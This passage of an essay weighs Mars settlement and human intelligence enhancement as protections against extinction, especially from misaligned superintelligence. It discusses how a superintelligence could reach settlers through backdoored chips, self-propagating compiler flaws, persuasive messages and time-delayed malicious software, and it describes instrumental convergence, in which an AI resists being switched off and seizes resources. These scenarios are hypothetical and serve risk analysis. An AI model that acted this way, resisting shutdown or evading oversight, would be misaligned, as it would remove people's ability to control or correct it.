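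An archive protects against a different loss than a settlement does. It could help survivors recover, which makes a collapse less likely to be permanent, but it is useless if nobody survives. Survivors on Earth who could no longer build rockets could not fetch a library from the Moon, and they could receive its contents by radio only if the archive still had power and they still had receivers. A copy in a dry cave would be easier for them to reach. Settlers on Mars could read their own copy, so the archive is more useful with a settlement than without one.

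### AI as the reason other civilisations are missing

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) links the case for settlement to superintelligence. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* suggests that AI may be the Great Filter, the step that almost no civilisation gets past. Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in the galaxy and that each invents AI early in its technical development. AI can improve quickly because the work is mostly computation, while energy, materials and a harsh environment limit space travel. A typical civilisation would therefore build superintelligence while it still lived on one planet, and the result would destroy it.

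Garrett thinks that such civilisations would send out detectable signals for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts this figure into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are broadcasting at any one time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

Here R* is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the average number of habitable planets per system. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then advanced technology appear. L is the number of years for which a civilisation broadcasts. Astronomers put the product of the first three terms at about 0.1 per year, and the optimists among them also use about 0.1 for the product of the next three. N is then about 0.01 × L, so if civilisations broadcast for 100 to 200 years, there would be one or two of them, possibly including our own. If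 they broadcast for a million years, there would be about 10,000.

The calculation shows that short lifetimes fit the silence, but it is weak evidence that AI causes them. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller for the three terms about life and intelligence. Those values would explain the silence without an AI catastrophe, however long civilisations lasted.

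The dangers Garrett describes depend on people and AI sharing one planet, and he argues that settling several widely separated worlds would divide the risk. If a misaligned AI destroyed one world, people elsewhere might survive and learn from the failure immediately. People could also study advanced AI in isolation on some worlds before anyone ran it where most people lived.

Both benefits require the disaster to stay on the world where it began. This is harder to ensure for a test site, because researchers elsewhere need to receive the results, and the link that carries them is also a route out for the AI. If the researchers cut the link, they learn nothing. They could narrow it, for instance by accepting only short measurements, but they would learn less.

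Amodei's objection that a runaway superintelligence would be visible from afar also applies to Garrett's argument, since Garrett expects machines to be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. If AI is the Great Filter, it must usually perish along with its makers or stay at home. In one of Garrett's scenarios, automated weapons escalate a conflict into a global nuclear war that destroys both AI and its makers. A self-sufficient settlement would then have a good chance of surviving, because no AI would be left on Earth to pursue it. This scenario is consistent with our seeing no signs of other civilizations, but it does not show that people on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence that outlived its makers.

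Garrett doubts that a settlement will be ready before superintelligence arrives. He recommends working toward one anyway, together with international regulation of AI, which he considers very difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Many worlds over many centuries

A second world is worth more over longer periods. In the figures below, each inhabited world is assumed to have a 10 percent chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone on it and affects no other world. There is also assumed to be a 1 percent chance per century of a disaster that kills everyone everywhere, and people from surviving worlds are assumed to always resettle a lost one by the next century.

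| Inhabited worlds | Chance per century of losing them all | Further centuries humanity can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 8 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 90 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99 |

The second and third worlds bring most of the benefit. After that, only reducing the shared danger makes much difference. If the shared danger were 10 percent per century, which is Ord's estimate for unaligned AI over the next hundred years, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries on one world and at most nine on any number of worlds. The long-run case for settlement is therefore strong if most dangers are local, but modest if the largest one threatens every world.

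Thorstad doubts that settling space would lower the risk enough to end the present "time of perils", and notes that some catastrophe may come before the settlements do. In his framework, the value of removing this century's risk depends heavily on how quickly settlements make humanity safer. If the risk started at 20 percent per century and settlements cut it to 1 percent after two centuries, removing this century's risk would raise the expected number of centuries humanity survives from about 65 to 81, a gain of 16. The gain would be less than four centuries if settlements took ten centuries to have that effect, and one century if the risk stayed at 20 percent.

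Rendall replied to Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He accepted that many settlements, perhaps most, would be vulnerable, but thought that some would not be. He argued that war between distant worlds would be slow and mostly pointless, and that people who hardly deal with each other have little to fight about. He also questioned whether planets would share the risk from misaligned AI as fully as Ord believes. An AI that travels as information needs someone to receive it, and some settlers would refuse to listen, perhaps because they had left Earth for religious or moral reasons or specifically to preserve humanity.

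For Rendall's argument to hold, only a few such settlements need to succeed. If ten settlements each had an independent 10 percent chance of cutting themselves off effectively, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would do so. He admitted that isolation would be imperfect, since even totalitarian governments could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into tuning in. Settlers might need their own superintelligence to keep it out, which would require solving alignment first.

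He also suggested that some settlers might survive by giving up modern technology, or by losing it in a disaster. That could work only on a planet where people can breathe the air and grow food outdoors. Earth is the only such planet in the solar system, and people on Mars who lost their technology would die. This part of Rendall's case therefore depends on travel between the stars, and one of his readers objected that humanity may well not survive until then if the risk is as high as many people believe. The same reader pointed out that an AI set on killing people could send an armed probe, which needs nobody to receive it.

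Rendall's defence conflicts with Garrett's. Garrett wants settlements to communicate so that they can learn from each other's failures, but Rendall's safest settlements survive because they don't communicate. Isolated settlements would also be unlikely to resettle a world that had died, so they would give less protection than the table suggests. Musk's planned city, with a million people, regular ships and SpaceX's own AI, would be far from isolated, so anyone who wanted a refuge of Rendall's kind would have to plan a different sort of colony.

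### Protection against other dangers

Many people who doubt that settlers could hide from a superintelligence accept that settlement would help against other dangers. Ord similarly judges that war and disease are less likely than unaligned AI to affect several planets at once. The case for settlement as protection against these other dangers relies on physical separation and doesn't require predicting what a superintelligence would want.

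In a pandemic, the distance would provide the six-month quarantine that Musk described. Greenhouses on Mars would survive a nuclear winter on Earth, as long as the settlement was not attacked in the war. Distance would protect against some unknown dangers but not others. Among Pamlin and Armstrong's strange examples, a pollutant that sterilised everyone would stay on Earth, but a fatally addictive computer game could reach Mars in a few minutes.

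Ord's estimates give some idea of how much a settlement could reduce existential risk. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics and the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30 each. If a settlement already existed and halved both, it would remove a total risk of 1 in 30, as much as cutting his estimate for unaligned AI by a third. That is a large benefit for a measure that does nothing about AI, but it is probably an overestimate, because some unforeseen dangers would cross between planets and because Ord's figures include permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction.

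This protection lasts only if the settlement can produce everything it needs, including medicines, computer chips and spare parts for the machines that make its air.

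## The case for making people more intelligent

Greater intelligence, unlike a settlement, could help people before a catastrophe starts. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argued that cleverer people could protect themselves better against natural hazards such as pandemics. They might also anticipate threats that nobody understands yet. Bostrom and Ord thought that reducing overall risk might be a strong reason to develop enhancement as soon as possible.

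Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it for a narrower purpose. They want people who are clever enough to solve alignment.

### A halt first, then better researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but that people are nowhere near solving it and cannot reliably tell whether they have. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold, even though knowing how ought to feel different from merely believing that one knows. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover their confident mistakes and few people get hurt, but a confident mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone.

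Some advocates of enhancement want researchers somewhat more intelligent than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. Einstein worked out general relativity from a few faint hints, long before clocks on satellites could have revealed gravity's effect on time.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its proposal. In their view, enhanced people come "pre-aligned" because they would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would need only enough intelligence to design a safe superintelligence, without being superintelligent themselves.

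Enhancement doesn't remove the problem of checking proposals, because someone who cannot judge an AI's proposal cannot judge an enhanced researcher's either. People could test the researcher's judgement on questions whose answers come later. If the researcher claims to be 95 percent sure of 200 predictions and about 190 come true, people have some reason to trust that confidence. But a good record in physics might not carry over to a problem nobody has solved. Beyond that, people would have to trust the researchers' motives, which is easier to justify for a human than for a machine, but only up to a point. One objection to copying human brains into computers in *Superintelligence 27* is that humans are often not that nice. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably fear a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, become more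 intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

The plan depends on first stopping the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even if medical advances soon produced researchers well beyond Einstein, they probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence in the middle of an arms race. The plan needs many such researchers, with years or decades to work. The halt is urgent, according to *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. MIRI's researchers would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* pointed out that an enhanced child born today would not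 be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years.

So the halt would provide the protection, and enhancement would be a way to end it safely. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway. They call enhancement the most promising of several options but say it is very uncertain whether it would work.

A long halt has a drawback for people now alive. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that an aligned superintelligence might have saved many of them. In most of the cases he modelled in 2026, the best delay for existing people is at most a few years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, and Yudkowsky and Soares think both are true.

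### The reversal test

In November 2025 tsvibt, a blogger who works on enhancement, made a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (short for "human intelligence amplification" and "existential risk"). Yudkowsky and Soares have a team of researchers in mind, but the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, assumes that anyone could have the enhancement. It discusses gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius.

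One of the blogger tsvibt's arguments is that making people more intelligent would probably lower existential risk. Making many people less intelligent would not lower the risk, tsvibt reasons, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one. The blogger adds that this is not a proof.

Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise intelligence, and also bad to lower it, has to explain why the present level is the best. Without a good explanation, they are probably favouring the present level because it is familiar. Bostrom and Ord designed this argument to expose status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, although about half would be expected to have received the gift they liked less.

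Bostrom and Ord doubted that evolution had already found the best level of intelligence, because conditions have changed. A bigger brain needs more food and a wider birth canal, which mattered more before people had cheap calories and caesarean sections. They also considered the burden of adjusting, the risk of a bad outcome, and the view that nobody owes better lives to people who may never exist. None of these objections convinced them that enhancement would do more harm than good.

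The reversal test is weaker when applied to AI. Someone might reject the first line and say that a less intelligent species would be safer. Ord attributes nearly all existential risk to technology that clever people invented, and a species that could not build computers would never face a misaligned AI. A person who believes this has no status quo bias for the test to expose. tsvibt could reply that lowering intelligence now would leave the computers in place and make people worse at handling them. That is a good reply, but it depends on timing, and the test compares only levels of intelligence.

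Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. If existential risk were lowest at an average IQ of 115, a gain of 5 points would help, but a gain of 50 might overshoot and leave people in more danger than before. Supporters of enhancement hope for gains of 30 to 50 points.

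Their second thought experiment is harder to dismiss. A poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a safe gene therapy exactly makes up for the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before it arrived. Almost nobody would want to keep poisoning the water to prevent that. Someone who opposes enhancement because it would hasten AI has to explain why that isn't also a reason to keep poisoning the water.

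### More ideas and more foresight

tsvibt thinks extra intelligence would help people achieve good things more than it would help them cause disasters. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only someone who knows where to cut, and what to do next, can help. In the same way, making an AI that wreaks havoc takes fewer ideas than making one that benefits humanity. Stephen McAleese gives a similar example in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*: engineers built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but still could not generate electricity from controlled fusion when he wrote in 2022.

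This is a reason to expect enhancement to help, but it doesn't mean a safe superintelligence would come first. Suppose a dangerous one requires ten hard ideas to build, and a safe one requires the same ten plus five more. At one idea a year, the dangerous machine is possible after 10 years and the safe one after 15. If enhancement doubles the speed, the dangerous machine is still possible first, after 5 years, and the safe one after 7.5. People would have to hold back from building the dangerous one for 2.5 years instead of 5, which is a benefit if they are holding back at all.

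The blogger next argues that some problems allow only one attempt. People can repeatedly try to build a powerful AI because a failed attempt usually kills nobody, but they may not get a second try once a misaligned superintelligence exists. Nobody can solve such a problem by trial and error, so theory and foresight matter more, and these depend on intelligence.

The value of making people more intelligent depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to superintelligence. If they do, alignment researchers get many attempts, and a large number of good researchers could do the work of a few geniuses. To make this more likely, McAleese suggested turning alignment problems into concrete challenges, splitting them into smaller parts and recruiting more people. If the lessons don't carry over, geniuses would be harder to replace.

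Foresight may also depend on more than IQ. A reader commenting on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and noted that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The estimate was revised to about 7.5 million after another reader objected to its assumptions. The author replied that strategic competence needs both high intelligence and other rare traits, and that intelligence is a poor substitute for those traits but makes people who have them far more effective.

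If one person in a thousand has those other traits, regardless of IQ, then raising the IQ of a million children to 145 would produce about a thousand people with both the traits and the high IQ. Those thousand might be very valuable, but their effect would depend on what the other 999,000 very clever people do.

### Whether people would still want to build it

Abundance might weaken the motive to build superintelligence. The blogger tsvibt argues that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to risk building a machine that might do it. A richer society could afford to watch AI developers more closely. The blogger also speculates that school and bullying may drive some gifted children toward AI research, and that more peers and better schools would prevent this.

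Bostrom's 2026 model allows a rough test of whether progress by human scientists would remove the motive to launch superintelligence. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If human scientists doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, the threshold would fall only to about 94 percent. They would have to give people 700 years to bring it down to 50 percent. For someone who decides by life expectancy, human progress removes the motive only if it delivers most of what superintelligence promises.

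Other people have motives for wanting AI that abundance would not remove. Companies may want it because it costs less than human experts and can work without rest. Centuries of growing wealth brought longer lives and more freedom, as tsvibt points out, but that wealth also paid for the laboratories and data centres used to develop AI.

The last argument is that smarter researchers would see the danger. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can tell from the first thousand cases of a new disease whether to be afraid. Similarly, a sufficiently clever AI researcher would feel the threat of a misaligned superintelligence as concrete and near. tsvibt grants that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more vivid.

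Some people who help build AI already see the danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills every person on the planet, and that thinking otherwise would be "hubris or insanity". He still considers building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. Bostrom helped make the danger famous, yet his 2026 paper mostly favours launching superintelligence fairly soon for the sake of people now alive. He has said he would not argue that this is the correct perspective. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom and Häggström disagree partly about how much to risk and for whose benefit, and more intelligence might not settle that.

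tsvibt also expects a social effect. AI developers can now dismiss critics as people who don't understand the technology. That would be harder if a large number of obviously cleverer and better-informed people said the same thing. There is already some evidence about this, since many senior AI researchers endorsed a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and development continued. The effect would have to be much stronger than it has been so far.

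### Faster progress on everything

Bostrom's 2014 book gives a reason to favour enhancement even if it brings superintelligence sooner. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of the relevant chapter, quotes him as expecting better minds to speed up work on machine intelligence, the control problem (keeping a superintelligence from harming people) and many other technical and economic problems.

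If everything speeds up equally, superintelligence arrives earlier, but people have done as much preparation by then as they otherwise would have, so the step risk of the transition is about the same. They have also spent fewer years exposed to state risks such as asteroids and nuclear war, so the total risk falls.

This benefit is small by the usual estimates. Using Ord's figures, McAleese put all state risks together at about 0.003 percent a year, so cutting a 40-year wait to 20 years would reduce the total risk by about 0.06 percentage points. He put engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other technological risks much higher, at about 8 percent over the century. But he treated these as step risks, which come with new inventions, and faster progress on everything would bring those inventions sooner.

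The argument therefore depends mostly on whether enhanced people would handle the transition better. Bostrom thought they might, because developers can improve machines by trial and error, while controlling them may require foresight and mathematical ability. More intelligent people may also understand sooner why the problem matters. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, records that Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, expected enhancement to be bad and pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational.

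McAleese's model shows how much depends on this. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work would lower the risk by one percentage point. He called both numbers very uncertain. The table applies them to a superintelligence that would otherwise arrive after 30 years. It assumes enhanced researchers work from the beginning, which overstates the benefit of enhancement.

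| Speed of AI development | Speed of alignment work | Years until superintelligence | Risk on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 30 | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 20 | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 20 | 10% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 15 | 27.5% |
| halted, with launch after 30 years | 1.5 times | 30 | 5% |

Unless AI development is halted, enhancement lowers the risk from superintelligence only if it speeds up alignment research more than AI development. During a halt, any speed-up of alignment research helps, because enhancement no longer brings the launch of superintelligence forward.

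McAleese leaned toward thinking that alignment would gain more from enhancement, for Bostrom's reasons. He still left enhancement off his list of actions very likely to be beneficial, partly because the first enhanced generation would probably come too late if AI progress was fast. He also thought enhancement would be a reason to delay superintelligence, because more competent descendants could then manage its arrival. In his model, state risks alone would allow a delay of a thousand years, but the risks from other new technologies would not.

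### Joining brains to computers

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly in the hope that a fast connection between brains and computers would let people keep pace with AI. Musk assumes that AI will keep improving and that people will join it, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want cleverer humans to work on alignment while AI development stands still.

*AI as IA* (2025) expects the pressure for such a fusion to grow, because more people may fear becoming obsolete as specialised AI systems surpass them at work and even at activities such as moral deliberation. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) describes two technologies that supporters propose in response to superintelligence. One is an implant that carries information into and out of the brain. The other is brain tissue, grown from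 stem cells, that surgeons would add to a person's own. The paper warns that an implant could make it unclear whether the user's consent is their own, and that added tissue could change who the person is.

To protect anyone from superintelligence, a person joined to a computer would have to keep up with the best AI working alone, and the human part would have to stay in charge. Suppose the abilities of the brain and the computer add up, and each contributes 1 unit. The joined person has 2 units, twice as many as the computer alone. Once computers are a hundred times better, the joined person still keeps up, with 101 units against 100, but the computer supplies 99 percent of the thinking.

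In chess, teams of a person and a program once beat programs playing alone, but programs are now so strong that the person adds little. This does no harm in chess, because the program has no goal except winning the game. But a person whose thinking came almost entirely from a computer would be safe only if the computer was aligned, so researchers would have to solve alignment before merging people with computers could protect anyone. A brain implant would give a misaligned computer a direct connection to the brain of the person who was supposed to control it.

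## Would a superintelligence reach the settlement too?

A contributor to Arbital's debate page *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony* compares a second planet to a second server, which keeps a website running when the first fails for a reason nobody anticipated. But if both servers run the same program, one bug can crash both, however far apart they are.

To protect people from a superintelligence, a settlement on Mars would have to avoid this kind of correlated failure. Another contributor to the Arbital page thought a colony would be "about as useful as a warm scarf" against AI. Nathan Bouscal, in a comment quoted on the page, said he had heard no significant disagreement on that point. These are only a few people's opinions online, but they have good reasons behind them, since a superintelligence could get from Earth to Mars in several ways and the settlers would have to block them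 all.

### Ways across

A superintelligence might not need to reach the settlement, since a settlement that relied on supplies from Earth would die when its spare parts ran out. Chips will probably be among the last things settlers learn to make. SpaceX wants factories on the Moon that would build AI satellites mostly from local material but import microchips and other light components from Earth, according to *SpaceX включилась в борьбу за лунную базу NASA* (2026), a Russian report whose title means "SpaceX has joined the contest for NASA's lunar base". Importing chips makes economic sense because they weigh little and are very hard to manufacture, but they are also very hard to inspect. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and a few thousand of them could carry out a hidden function.

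Equipment shipped to Mars is a danger if a superintelligence exists for months or years before anyone realises that it is misaligned. In that time it could help to design the settlement's pumps, robots and control systems. Making everything locally would not fully solve this, because the first local factories would use designs, machines and software from Earth. Even a compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into machine instructions, can copy a hidden flaw into everything it builds, including later versions of itself.

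A superintelligence could reach the settlement more easily through its data link. Settlers would want software updates, medical advice, scientific papers and messages from their families, and a computer on Mars would have to open each file. Some files without malicious code could also do harm by persuading whoever read them.

Physical travel is the hardest route to block. Roytburg writes that SpaceX would have to move millions of tons of cargo to build its Martian city. After a takeover, the superintelligence would control the shipyards and launch pads used for this work. Its ships would need no air or food and could accelerate faster than a human body can stand. Building more transport to found a settlement therefore also makes a settlement easier to attack.

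The settlers would see a ship coming months ahead, but they would need weapons to stop it, and they would have to succeed every time. Earth and Mars line up for a fuel-efficient crossing about 46 times a century. If a superintelligence attacked each time, with a 10 percent chance of success per attack, the settlement would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving the century. For people on Mars, a hostile superintelligence on Earth would therefore be a state risk, meaning one that accumulates for as long as the situation lasts.

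### AI in the settlement from the first landing

SpaceX plans to build its settlements with AI, so settlers might not leave AI behind. The company took over xAI in order to put data centres in space, according to AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026). *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future*, a page by the investor DFJ Growth, quotes Musk as saying that this work will "fund and enable self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars". SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists AI as one of the company's three businesses, along with space and connectivity, and describes its computing infrastructure as "starting on Earth with the goal of extending to space".

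On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved the orbital part of the plan, allowing SpaceX to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites, called Starmind, that would serve as data centres (*SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They would orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up and connect to Earth through SpaceX's Starlink internet network, with the first satellite due by November 2033 (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Musk expects to move faster. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in less than 36 months, space would be the cheapest place to put AI.

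If the plan works, AI will have a backup off Earth before people do. If a war destroyed power grids on the ground, the satellites would keep running on sunlight until they wore out. They would not be self-sufficient, since replacements would need chips from Earth. But if AI caused a disaster that killed everyone on Earth, the disaster would no longer be certain to shut that AI down.

Musk eventually wants robots to build satellite factories on the Moon and an electromagnetic launcher to throw the satellites farther into space, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*. He also plans to send robots to Mars before people. In the 2025 version of the plan, described in Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*, five Starships without crews would land in 2027 carrying Optimus, a humanoid robot made by Musk's car company Tesla, and the first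 people would follow as early as 2029. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* reports that in February 2026 Musk turned to the Moon first and delayed the Mars flights by about five to seven years. In July he said he still plans to use AI robots on both worlds, according to dpa-AFX's *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026).

SpaceX has warned investors that its orbital data centres and settlements rely on unproven technology and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). But if anyone does build the city, machines running AI will probably put up the walls and install the air supply before the first residents move in.

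This matters more on Mars than on Earth. People can walk out of an office building if its control system fails, but settlers on Mars would have nowhere else to go, and whoever controlled their air, heat and power could kill everyone indoors within hours or days. A misaligned AI running the settlement could do this by itself, with no signal from Earth.

Settlers could reduce the danger by using simple controllers with manual overrides, and by buying them from a different company than the one that trains the most powerful AI on Earth. This would take more labour, which will be scarce. A small community that moved to Mars specifically to escape AI might accept the extra work, but a company trying to grow a settlement to a million people would have a strong incentive to avoid it.

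### What a delay of minutes can stop

The signal delay that Musk counts on hinders an attacker who has to steer a break-in from Earth, but not a program that works on its own once it arrives. Mars rovers already work partly on their own because the delay prevents anyone from driving them live. Their operators send a list of instructions, and the rovers find their own way around rocks. Distance would therefore give the least protection against the most capable attackers, whose programs would be best at making their own decisions.

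The limited capacity of the link to Earth may protect the settlers more than the distance does. Suppose a superintelligence took up a trillion bytes. Copying itself to Mars would take about three months over a link that carried a million bits a second, and the settlers might notice. At a billion bits a second, it would take a little over two hours. A small outpost might manage with the slower link, but a city of a million people would want one closer to the faster speed.

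A slow link would help much less if Mars already had powerful AI. The attacker would then only need to send a short message that changed what the local system did, instead of sending a superintelligence. A few thousand bytes would be enough, and any working link would carry them in a moment.

Settlers could also quarantine software, as they would passengers, by running each update on an isolated computer for six months before installing it anywhere else. This would catch ordinary bugs and attacks that begin within that time. But unlike a biological virus, a malicious program could be set to activate on a date after the quarantine ends.

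The surest defence is to cut off all communication with Earth. Settlers on Mars would get some practice at this, because about every two years the Sun comes between the planets and disrupts radio contact for around two weeks. It would be hard to know when to make the silence permanent. The settlers would notice at once if Earth's cities went dark, but if a superintelligence took over quietly and kept sending the usual news and messages from relatives, they would have to cut themselves off from everyone they knew on Earth while nothing seemed to be wrong.

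### Whether it would have a reason to

Bostrom argued in 2014 that a superintelligence able to reach Mars would probably have a reason to go, because some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. He called this instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep one lamp in Nevada lit for as long as possible. It does not care about Mars or hate anyone. But it can't keep the lamp lit if somebody switches the machine off, so it has a reason to protect itself. It will need electricity and spare parts for a very long time, so it has a reason to gather energy and materials. It also has a reason to deal with anyone who might interfere.

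Settlers on Mars might interfere with a superintelligence's plans by returning to Earth or by building a second superintelligence that would use the electricity for something else. To survive without help from Earth, they would have to be excellent engineers with powerful computers and plenty of energy, and those skills and resources would make them a threat. An isolated village without electricity would be much less of a threat, but nobody could live that way on Mars.

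Mars is less attractive for its resources, because Earth is closer and has about ten times as much matter. A machine on Earth would presumably start with what was nearby, but it could mine Earth and build in space at the same time, and space has far more energy. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, put the Sun's output at about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly forty trillion times the 10^13 or so that humanity generates. To capture much of that energy, a machine could surround the Sun with collectors. If some of them shaded Mars, the settlers would lose their sunlight and warmth even if the machine wasn't targeting them. Garrett makes the related point that a superintelligence might regard living things, which need energy and space, as a nuisance.

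Some people expect a superintelligence to spare humans because doing so would take so few of its resources. Mars receives only about one part in twenty billion of the Sun's light, so a machine could leave the settlers all of it and lose almost no energy. It might also want to study people, since life on Earth is the result of billions of years of evolution and may be unique. Sceptics reply that a machine would need some reason to give up even a small amount of resources. It might also lose interest in studying people, or its curiosity might lead it to dissect them.

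A superintelligence that spared Mars because doing so took few resources, or because Mars was interesting, would probably spare Earth for the same reasons. Earth also receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and most of the life worth studying is there. If it spared Earth, there would be no extinction for the settlement to prevent. The settlement saves humanity only if the superintelligence kills everyone on Earth, including people in Australia and on remote islands, but leaves the settlement alone.

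A superintelligence might use all its resources on Earth and leave the settlers alone if its goal concerned only Earth and it cared so little about the future that it ignored threats decades away. If it valued each year 10 percent less than the one before, an attack from Mars in fifty years would count for about half a percent as much as an attack today.

Critics say that this picks out a convenient case. One of them pointed out that some possible AIs would also spare anyone dressed in green, but nobody proposes green clothes as a precaution, although they are much cheaper than a city on Mars. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mars is far away and hard to reach, and an AI trained on tasks on Earth might well have goals that stop there, while there is no similar reason to expect green clothes to help. But the example of the lamp shows that a goal limited to Earth would protect the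 settlers only if the AI were also short-sighted, badly mistaken about them, or unable to act.

### The machines nobody has seen

If superintelligences usually gathered energy and removed rivals, astronomers might expect to see signs of this around other stars. This is a problem for Garrett's suggestion that AI is the Great Filter, because the machines should be visible even if their makers are gone. Garrett mentions a project to send lightweight electronic probes to the nearest star, perhaps this century.

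Wright and colleagues explain why even slow travellers should be widespread by now. The fastest probes launched so far move at about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it at that speed would take a billion years, and nothing in physics or engineering rules out probes ten times faster. Allowing for stops to build new ships, they conclude that a spacefaring species would fill the galaxy, which is about ten billion years old, in less than a billion years.

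They also explain how astronomers could detect such a species in another galaxy without receiving a message from it. Any machine that uses energy eventually gives it off as heat. If the species surrounded a star with energy collectors, the star would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in infrared, which sky surveys can search for.

In Garrett's own optimistic version of the Drake equation, about one civilisation per century starts broadcasting somewhere in the galaxy. At a steady rate, that makes ten million civilisations in the last billion years. If a superintelligence replaced each one, and only one in a million of those machines spread through the galaxy, about ten would have done so. To explain why nobody has seen any, someone has to claim that practically every superintelligence died or did not spread.

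Wright and colleagues call this kind of explanation the "monocultural fallacy", the mistake of assuming that every alien species behaves the same way. One species might not like to travel, but it is much harder to believe that none of ten million species ever wanted to. The same objection applies to machines, especially since almost any goal would give them a reason to expand.

A participant in the online discussion *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* suggests that a large ship travelling at a good fraction of the speed of light would leave traces visible from far away, but one travelling at a few thousand kilometres a second might not. The galaxy could therefore contain machines that nobody has noticed, which would weaken the objection. The slower speed would not protect settlers on Mars, because at a thousand kilometres a second a ship could reach them from Earth in less than a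 day when the planets are closest.

If the silence means only that civilisations are extremely rare, we can't infer from it what a superintelligence would do to a neighbouring planet. The silence is good news for settlers only if it means that superintelligences tend to perish soon after their makers.

### What the settlement is worth

A short formula combines these considerations. The amount by which a settlement lowers the chance of human extinction from a particular danger is

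benefit = p × s × (1 − f)

where p is the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone on Earth, s is the chance that a self-sufficient settlement exists when it happens, and f is the chance that the settlement falls too. The table uses Ord's estimates for p over the next hundred years, which are somewhat too high for this purpose because they include disasters that leave survivors. The values of s and f are only illustrations.

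| Danger | p | s | f | Benefit in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 95% | 0.025 |
| AI, twice as likely | 20% | 5% | 95% | 0.05 |
| AI, settlement twice as likely to exist | 10% | 10% | 95% | 0.05 |
| AI, settlement slightly safer | 10% | 5% | 90% | 0.05 |
| AI, settlement much safer | 10% | 5% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 5% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Engineered pandemic, settlement certain to survive | 3.3% | 5% | 0% | 0.17 |

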